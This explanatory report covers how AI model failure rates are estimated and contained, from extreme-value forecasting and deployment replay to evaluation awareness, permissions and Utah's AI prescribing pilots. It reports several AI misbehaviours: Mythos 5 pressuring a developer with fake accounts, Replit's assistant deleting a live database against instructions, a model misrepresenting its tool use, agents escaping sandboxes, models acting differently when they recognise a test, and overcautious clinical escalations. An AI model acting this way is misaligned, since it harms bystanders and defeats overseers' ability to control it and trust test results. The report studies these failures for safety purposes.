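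A test with no failures at all needs different treatment. The standard formula for a margin of error breaks down in this case, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. It would give a margin of zero, as if a clean test proved that failure was impossible. Statisticians use the *rule of three* instead. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives it by looking for the failure rate $p$ at which $n$ clean tests in a row would have only a 5 per cent chance:

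$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \log(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. But a rate of 0.03 per cent still allows 30,000 failures in 100 million similar uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, a developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

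Developers can easily overstate $n$. Suppose they run 100 prompts 100 times each and see no failures in the 10,000 replies. If 1 per cent of all prompts make the model fail every time and the others never do, there is a 37 per cent chance that the test included none of the bad prompts. The true failure rate would be 1 per cent, over 30 times the limit calculated with $n = 10{,}000$. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that failures cluster on particular prompts, so variety in the prompts matters more than the number of replies.

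Missed failures also weaken the result. If a grader detects only 60 per cent of failures, 10,000 tests with no detected failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.05 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The rule of three treats all clean tests alike. But of two prompts that both get a refusal on the first try, one might get a harmful answer once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to forecast failures that a test was too small to reveal.

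The researchers define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply sampled for that query shows the behaviour in question. One way to measure it is to sample many replies and count those that show the behaviour. In most of their experiments, they instead chose one harmful answer for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and multiplied the model's next-token probabilities to get the chance of exactly that answer. This takes a single run of the network, and it can measure probabilities far too small to show up in sampling.

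Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ queries. A test with 1,000 queries gives an estimate of $Q(100)$ and a rougher one of $Q(1{,}000)$, but it can't estimate $Q(100{,}000)$ directly. Hydrologists use extreme-value theory to solve a similar problem, estimating the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

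According to this theory, the extremes of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, describes the highest values of $-\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability. It follows that

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}.$$

The constants $c$ and $k$ come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks $-\log Q$ by the same factor, which is two thirds in the made-up example below.

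| Number of queries | $-\log_{10} Q$ | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If a developer sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries, almost certainly none would contain the harmful answer. According to the forecast, though, a deployment of 100,000 queries is likely to include one that produces the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

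The same curve helps to estimate the chance of at least one failure across all $n$ queries, which is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent.

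Some of the misses must have been far larger, because the average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The average error in the probability itself was below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer would want to know, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast the highest probability with which any one set would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned option in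 a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points.

These forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to the model, while the simulated ones did not. The fitted line also depends on only ten queries, so another test sample could give a noticeably different forecast. They checked deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

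### Replaying real conversations

One way to make test prompts resemble real ones is to take them from real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it had started doing this before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its results.

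The researchers start with ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use and producing sexual content that OpenAI forbids. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers have real conversations checked in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

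The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The study compares replaying conversations with OpenAI's older approach, which uses difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When the frequency of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

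The naive forecast that every rate will stay the same was much harder to beat. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 but was no better overall, partly because many rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2. Eleven kinds had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay was closer for eight of them. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, though nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

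The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the test set-up. Most of the largest errors remained, so the set-up must have differed from the live service in ways that affected the results. If it had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

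Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files, databases and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, then used a detector to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first the detector picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of network services.

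Outsiders can't see OpenAI's recent conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to give an independent auditor a rough idea of which failures are common.

Replaying old conversations is still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but that works only if the old conversations include the kind of situation that triggers the failure.

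### Predicting when one conversation will turn

A failure rate can't be used to predict when a particular conversation will go wrong. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* (October 2026) describes a formula meant to do this, which the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo presented that month in the journal *Patterns*. They argue that the order of a user's prompts can drastically change a chatbot's answers and lead to tipping points, where helpful replies suddenly give way to harmful ones. The formula tracks what the article calls the AI's internal "compass needle", and they say it can easily predict these points.

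This would make individual cases predictable, which is more useful to a user than knowing an average. But the claim is about certain chatbots, and a formula that describes a tipping point in one model may not locate it in another with different training. Its practical value also depends on how many false alarms it raises in conversations not used to develop it. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and a warning system catches 99 per cent of harmful replies but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million replies, it would catch 99 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one warning in a hundred would be correct.

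If the order of prompts matters this much, developers should test whole conversations as well as single questions. OpenAI's replay method does part of this, since it keeps everything up to the user's latest message.

### Changes in users, tools and tasks

A model's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks it is given, so the rate can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 0.01 per cent of ordinary tasks and in 1 per cent of tasks that involve a live database. If database tasks make up 1 per cent of the test, the overall rate is about 0.02 per cent. If they grow to 20 per cent of the agent's work in use, the rate rises to about 0.21 per cent, about ten times the rate in the test.

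An operator who has measured the two rates separately can recalculate the total as the mixture changes, but not if the new mixture includes a kind of task that the test left out. If nobody gave the agent a database during testing, its record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of what it would do with one. Rewording a prompt can have a similar but smaller effect, because of the prompt sensitivity described earlier.

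Such changes are common. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The researchers drew their test conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

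More capable models make the problem worse, because people give them work they would not have given earlier models. Williams and colleagues caution that their good results across the GPT-5 series don't show that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what models can do. A shift in prompts can also expose a failure that training has tied to a particular context, such as the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found only on prompts resembling the bad training data.

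### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, creates a difference between testing and use that a larger sample can't remove. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "I think you're testing me" during a safety test. The model behaved similarly in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

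The frequency depends heavily on what researchers count. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2:

| What they measured | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how it is being overseen | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

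GPT-5.2 can therefore identify almost any traditional test when asked, often from obvious cues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". It mentions unprompted that it might be in a test much less often. All three figures for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real conversations, which is good evidence that replay avoids most of the cues.

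Removing examples of evaluation awareness from the training data may not stop models from developing it. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research describes an experiment that removed every such example at an early stage of training. Evaluation awareness still increased during the rest of a short training run. Hobbhahn expects the same result at any company that trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

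Anthropic's latest figures come from Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. They also matter for ordinary users, because Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the company's audit, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice.

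cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says very little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a serious gap. The 43 per cent is not the share of tests in which Mythos 5.2 hid bad intentions, since a model that suspects a test might become more cautious or might take risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

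The second possibility occurred in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier model Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that everything was simulated therefore can't explain all of its behaviour. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a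 test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of the test. Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply different things about the models' behaviour in use, which the test was meant to predict.

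### How much a passed test is worth

In September 2026, an OpenAI researcher argued in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about what models would do if people could no longer control them. Some tests use "honeypots", scenarios that seem to offer a model a chance to misbehave unobserved. The researcher expects models to recognise these scenarios and behave well for that reason. On this view, models may already have reached the highest level of capability at which anyone can trust reassuring test results.

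Bayes' rule helps to show how much of this is right. After a model passes a test, the odds that it is safe become

$$\text{odds before the test} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}.$$

Suppose a safe model passes a honeypot 99.9 per cent of the time. If an unsafe model doesn't recognise the honeypot as a test and passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about ten. If the unsafe model usually recognises it and passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.05. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the model recognises every version by the same cues. A failure is still strong evidence that the model is unsafe, because an unsafe model is 50 times as likely to fail as a safe one. This supports Järviniemi and colleagues' advice.

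The researcher's argument is therefore strong for reassuring test results from a model with a reason to hide how it would behave in use. It is much weaker for the many failures that don't depend on whether the model recognises a test. A model that invents a birthday because it hasn't learned the right one will probably also invent one in a test it recognises.

Which tests a model recognises as tests can matter more than how many it recognises. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but recognises 43 per cent of them, and its good behaviour in those is uninformative. If the recognised tests are a random selection, 5,700 useful tests remain, and the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent. But if they include every test of what the model does when it could copy itself to another computer, there is no useful evidence about that behaviour.

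The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and replayed conversations show that this can work for everyday use. But everyday conversations rarely give a model an opportunity to do something drastic. To test for drastic behaviour, researchers have to invent such opportunities, and it is hard to make them convincing without putting real people or systems at risk.

Researchers can also inspect the model's internal representations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2, and find signs that the model has identified a possible test even when its output doesn't mention one. They can then suppress the internal pattern that represents being tested and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which would supply the kind of measurement that cheema wants. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may behave consistently, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern. Anthropic's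 *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A third approach is to accept that models will recognise tests and aim for what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, where a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude. To confirm it, however, developers would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour when it is convinced the situation is real. They can observe the latter most dependably in actual use, where a failure may already have done harm by the time anyone records it.

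## Building dependable systems around a variable model

Tests can't always show how a model will behave in use, but the people who deploy it can limit the damage from failures. How much predictability they need depends largely on what checks the output goes through before it takes effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* contrasts a coding assistant, whose suggestions a programmer reads before using them, with an agent that works unattended. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant but unfit to work alone. Some tasks, such as brainstorming, even call for variety, because a tool that offered the same ideas every time wouldn't help much.

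### Reliability and accuracy

The paper, by Princeton researchers, proposes twelve metrics in four groups. The consistency metrics compare repeated runs of a task: whether they all succeed or all fail, whether they involve similar steps in a similar order, and whether they cost about the same. The robustness metrics measure the share of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded. The predictability metrics compare the agent's stated confidence with its results. The safety metrics count broken rules, such as paying a refund without checking who is asking for it, and grade the harm.

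The main consistency metric is *outcome consistency*. If $p_i$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $i$, then over $N$ tasks

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2p_i-1)^2.$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Share of tasks on which five runs all succeed |
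|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 20% of tasks | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| Fails every task 20% of the time | 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| Always fails the same 80% of tasks | 20% | 1 | 20% |

The first two agents are equally accurate. If all the first agent's failures involve international orders, a company can send those orders to its staff and let the agent handle everything else without error. The second agent can fail on any order, so no such rule would help.

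The first agent is easier to use safely only if someone can find the pattern in its errors. If no one can, the second may be the better choice for tasks that allow voting, because taking the majority answer from five runs would raise its accuracy to 94 per cent, while the first agent would stay at 80 per cent.

The third agent shows a weakness of the formula, which gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. This matters for the paper's finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that large models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. But a model's score on a task also drops from 1 to 0 when it improves from never solving the task to solving it half the time. Error-incoherence has much the same problem.

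The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers, and the agent can change their bookings or pay refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways, injected tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the names and formats of the data.

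Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, whereas the agents in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* mostly kept to one order. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but rewording still lowered the accuracy of many. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

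These measurements are fairly rough. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0. The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Leaving out the faulty tasks made agents look better calibrated, since confident agents were no longer marked down because of wrong answer keys. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but it predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether the gap has persisted in the newest models.

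The overall score leaves out safety because an agent can have a high safety score even if it occasionally does severe harm. The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, so an agent that did the worst possible harm in 1 per cent of its tasks would score 0.99. The researchers therefore treat any fall in safety as a separate objection to deployment, which consistency cannot offset.

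### Knowing which cases will fail

An agent that fails erratically would be much easier to use if its confidence ratings showed when it was likely to be wrong. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. They scored these ratings for calibration and for *discrimination*, which is how often a successful task got a higher rating than a failed one.

A calibrated agent can be useless for deciding which cases a person should check. Suppose an agent handles 900 of 1,000 insurance claims correctly and reports 90 per cent confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A second agent, equally accurate, reports 95 per cent confidence in 800 claims, of which 760 are right, and 70 per cent in the other 200, of which 140 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but by sending those 200 claims to a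 person, the company would cut unchecked errors from 100 to 40.

The difference barely affects the paper's combined predictability score, which is 1 minus the *Brier score* (the average squared gap between confidence and result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0). The first agent gets 0.91 and the second 0.92, so anyone using confidence to decide which cases need review should look at discrimination separately.

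Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. On open-ended work, then, models have become better at estimating how often they fail but not at identifying which attempts failed. The ratings also came after the agent had finished, so a developer could use them to hold back a report for checking but not to stop a payment the agent had already made.

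People can also misjudge what a model can do when they generalize from one answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their opinion of a model's abilities after seeing it answer one question. Most of us would trust a colleague who solved a hard physics problem to add up a bill, and people make similar inferences about models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

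In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature the same year, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models in three families. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even on the easiest ones they made mistakes, and people did not reliably spot them. The later models declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible.

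Those models are now old, and Kelly and colleagues found that the best recent ones get nearly all simple prompts right. Fewer errors don't make the remaining ones easier to predict, though, and a user who has seen 50 good answers in a row has less reason to check the next one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists as an open question whether users judge agents' reliability accurately. It suggests testing whether people would be better at deciding when to trust an agent if they saw its measured failure rates instead of its own statements of confidence.

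### Limits that hold whatever the model writes

Engineers can limit what a component does without predicting its every output. As Hydari and Iqbal describe agents, the model's text becomes an action only when software parses it. If the software behind a refund agent accepts only four commands, any text the model writes leads to one of those four actions or to an error message. Developers can also enforce a format as the model writes, by having the software pick each token only from those that fit the format.

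A fixed format guarantees that a command is well formed, but not that it is correct. A $900 refund on a $90 order can still fit the format. The wrong charges and refunds on τ-bench were errors of this kind.

Withholding a permission prevents an agent from taking a forbidden action, while an instruction in the prompt only makes the action less likely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. An assistant with read-only access could not have done so. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises operators to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but to restrict its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". Separate software that the agent can't override should enforce the restrictions.

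If the payment system rejects any refund above $500 and stops after 200 refunds a day, the agent can't pay out more than $100,000 in a day. This holds for any model, prompt or temperature, and nobody needs to estimate a failure rate first. It depends on the payment system having no flaw the agent can exploit, and agents in cybersecurity tests have broken out of supposedly closed environments. An agent can also do harm with the permissions it needs for its job, for example by refusing refunds to 200 honest customers.

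Making actions reversible lets people correct an agent's mistakes before they do lasting damage, if somebody notices them in time. The software can move a file to a recycle bin when the agent asks to delete it, or hold a refund for an hour before paying. Some actions, such as emailing a medical record to a stranger, can't be made reversible.

Operators can also *pin* a system by keeping the same dated version of the model, its instructions and its tools, so that their test results stay relevant. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats evidence as expired when any of these parts changes, and calls for new tests of whatever the change affects. Even in a pinned system, the customers, websites and databases that the agent deals with can still change, and a provider may eventually withdraw the old model.

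An independent check can catch errors that all these limits allow. If an agent wrongly denies 2 per cent of claims and a checker misses one wrong denial in ten, only 0.2 per cent get through. The check helps much less when the checker is a copy of the same model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents that used the same model tended to fail together. If two agents are each wrong on 2 per cent of claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.04 per cent. If the second repeats 60 per cent of the first one's errors, both will be wrong on 1.2 per cent, 30 times as many.

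The most dependable checks use ordinary code rather than a language model. A few lines can check that a refund doesn't exceed the price of the order, and a programmer can verify those lines completely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls such code a "verified wrapper" around an agent that nobody could verify in the same way. The wrapper guarantees only the property it checks, so a refund within the limit may still go to a customer who didn't deserve one.

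A human reviewer can notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, but sees only what the system presents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong although no single part has obviously failed. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which is called *automation bias*. Approval also works only if software enforces it. OpenAI's Operator agent once made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to get. Even when approval is enforced, it guarantees only that somebody had a chance to refuse, and the decision can still be wrong.

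### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing several of these limits on a system that makes medical decisions. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using an AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne under a state pilot. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), an adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

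The main safeguard is a limit on what the AI can prescribe. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on the skin. Nolla's clinicians handle any other medication, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI therefore can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, however badly it misjudges a case. It could still choose an unsuitable cream or mistake another skin disease for acne.

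Human review starts out strict and becomes looser:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

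To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A badly faulty system would miss these thresholds, but 100 patients are too few to reveal rare harm. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, by the rule of three. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Even so, the best reason to expect no severe harm is the list of permitted treatments, which would protect patients equally well throughout.

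The third stage would detect repeated errors much better than isolated ones. A fault that gave 20 patients a month the wrong cream would have an 88 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the 10 per cent sample. A mistake that affected a single patient would have only a 10 per cent chance, unless that patient reported a side effect. Sampling therefore suits a system that fails consistently, because reviewers can find the fault without seeing every case.

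The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and exempts the company only for the activities in its proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes. Liability gives the company a financial reason to look for errors and leaves injured patients with someone to sue, though it doesn't itself prevent errors.

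An older Utah pilot shows how hard it is to interpret agreement with physicians. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI to handle renewals of 191 common medications. Fortune (2026) reported that month that no doctor was required, but about three months later a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that a hostile user might exploit, and the office pointed to "hard stops" that prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

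Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician to review a recommendation agreed 91 per cent of the time. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Some of the apparent errors were disagreements between doctors, so perfect agreement with any one doctor isn't a realistic target.

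The 97 per cent figure comes from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, who judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way of knowing. Their reviews were therefore a good check on the AI's reasoning but a weaker check on whether it had asked the right questions. The state has since begun an independent review.

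Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that, before the launch, Doctronic's AI had chosen a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99 per cent of urgent-care telehealth cases, and that its founders concluded from this that the AI could renew prescriptions safely. Those cases involved a different task, so the figure was weak evidence about renewals, and the later 91 per cent doesn't show that the system got worse.

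Reviewing physicians also thought that 31 per cent of the AI's clinical escalations were "overly cautious", and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay but would probably also let through some renewals that deserved a doctor's attention. Tuning would also change the system, so the 91 per cent figure would no longer describe it. The Utah Department of Commerce says another pilot in the state has stricter thresholds, requiring more than 98 per cent agreement on 250 requests and then more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

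The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the renewal pilot to stop until the state discussed it further. The board argued that patients who keep renewing a medication without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Agreement rates could show no sign of this harm, because each renewal can look reasonable even when the patient needs a different drug. The board also complained that nobody had consulted it about the renewal pilot, but its members did help develop the acne pilot.

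### Failure targets in aviation and industry

In Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts say they don't oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Some industries set numerical reliability standards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that aviation certifiers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial equipment, defines four safety integrity levels, and the paper reports that the strictest allows a probability of dangerous failure of about one in 100,000.

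By the rule of three, confirming the aviation target through flight experience alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Engineers instead combine evidence about individual parts, whose failures they understand, with backups that are unlikely to fail at the same time. Two independent backups that each fail once in 100,000 uses would fail together once in 10 billion. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they would fail together about once in a million uses. Agents that share a model can fail from the same cause, so they make poor backups for each other.

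Aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave deterministically. A language model with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels could meet the letter of that requirement and still be far from certifiable, because certifiers also want evidence that the software works correctly throughout its stated operating conditions.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* explains why these methods don't transfer directly to open-ended agents. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will work in. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, so what counts as a failure is ambiguous. It may also encounter web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in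 advance, and its software and users keep changing.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* is more optimistic that operators can define these things for each deployment. They can if they narrow the task. Utah's acne pilot, for example, accepts only adults with one common condition and allows only a few treatments. The objection is right about an agent that may do anything a user asks on the open web, because its work has no comparable boundary and its failure rate on a fixed test doesn't reliably predict how it will handle the next unusual job.

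This objection has less force against limits on actions. A spending cap holds whatever requests arrive, so nobody has to know their distribution. Similarly, the industrial standard applies its levels to protective functions, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high, and not to everything a chemical plant might do. An operator could hold the code that enforces a spending cap to the same target. A computer might take a few minutes to run 300,000 tests, which would support a failure rate of one in 100,000 if none failed.

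Restricting a model's permissions can't contain the harm caused by what it says. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying his ticket, contrary to the airline's policy. He paid full fare to attend a family funeral, and the airline then refused the refund. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. A cap on refunds would have made no difference, because the harm came from a wrong answer. The airline could have had the chatbot show its official policy page instead of composing an answer, though this would have made the chatbot less flexible.
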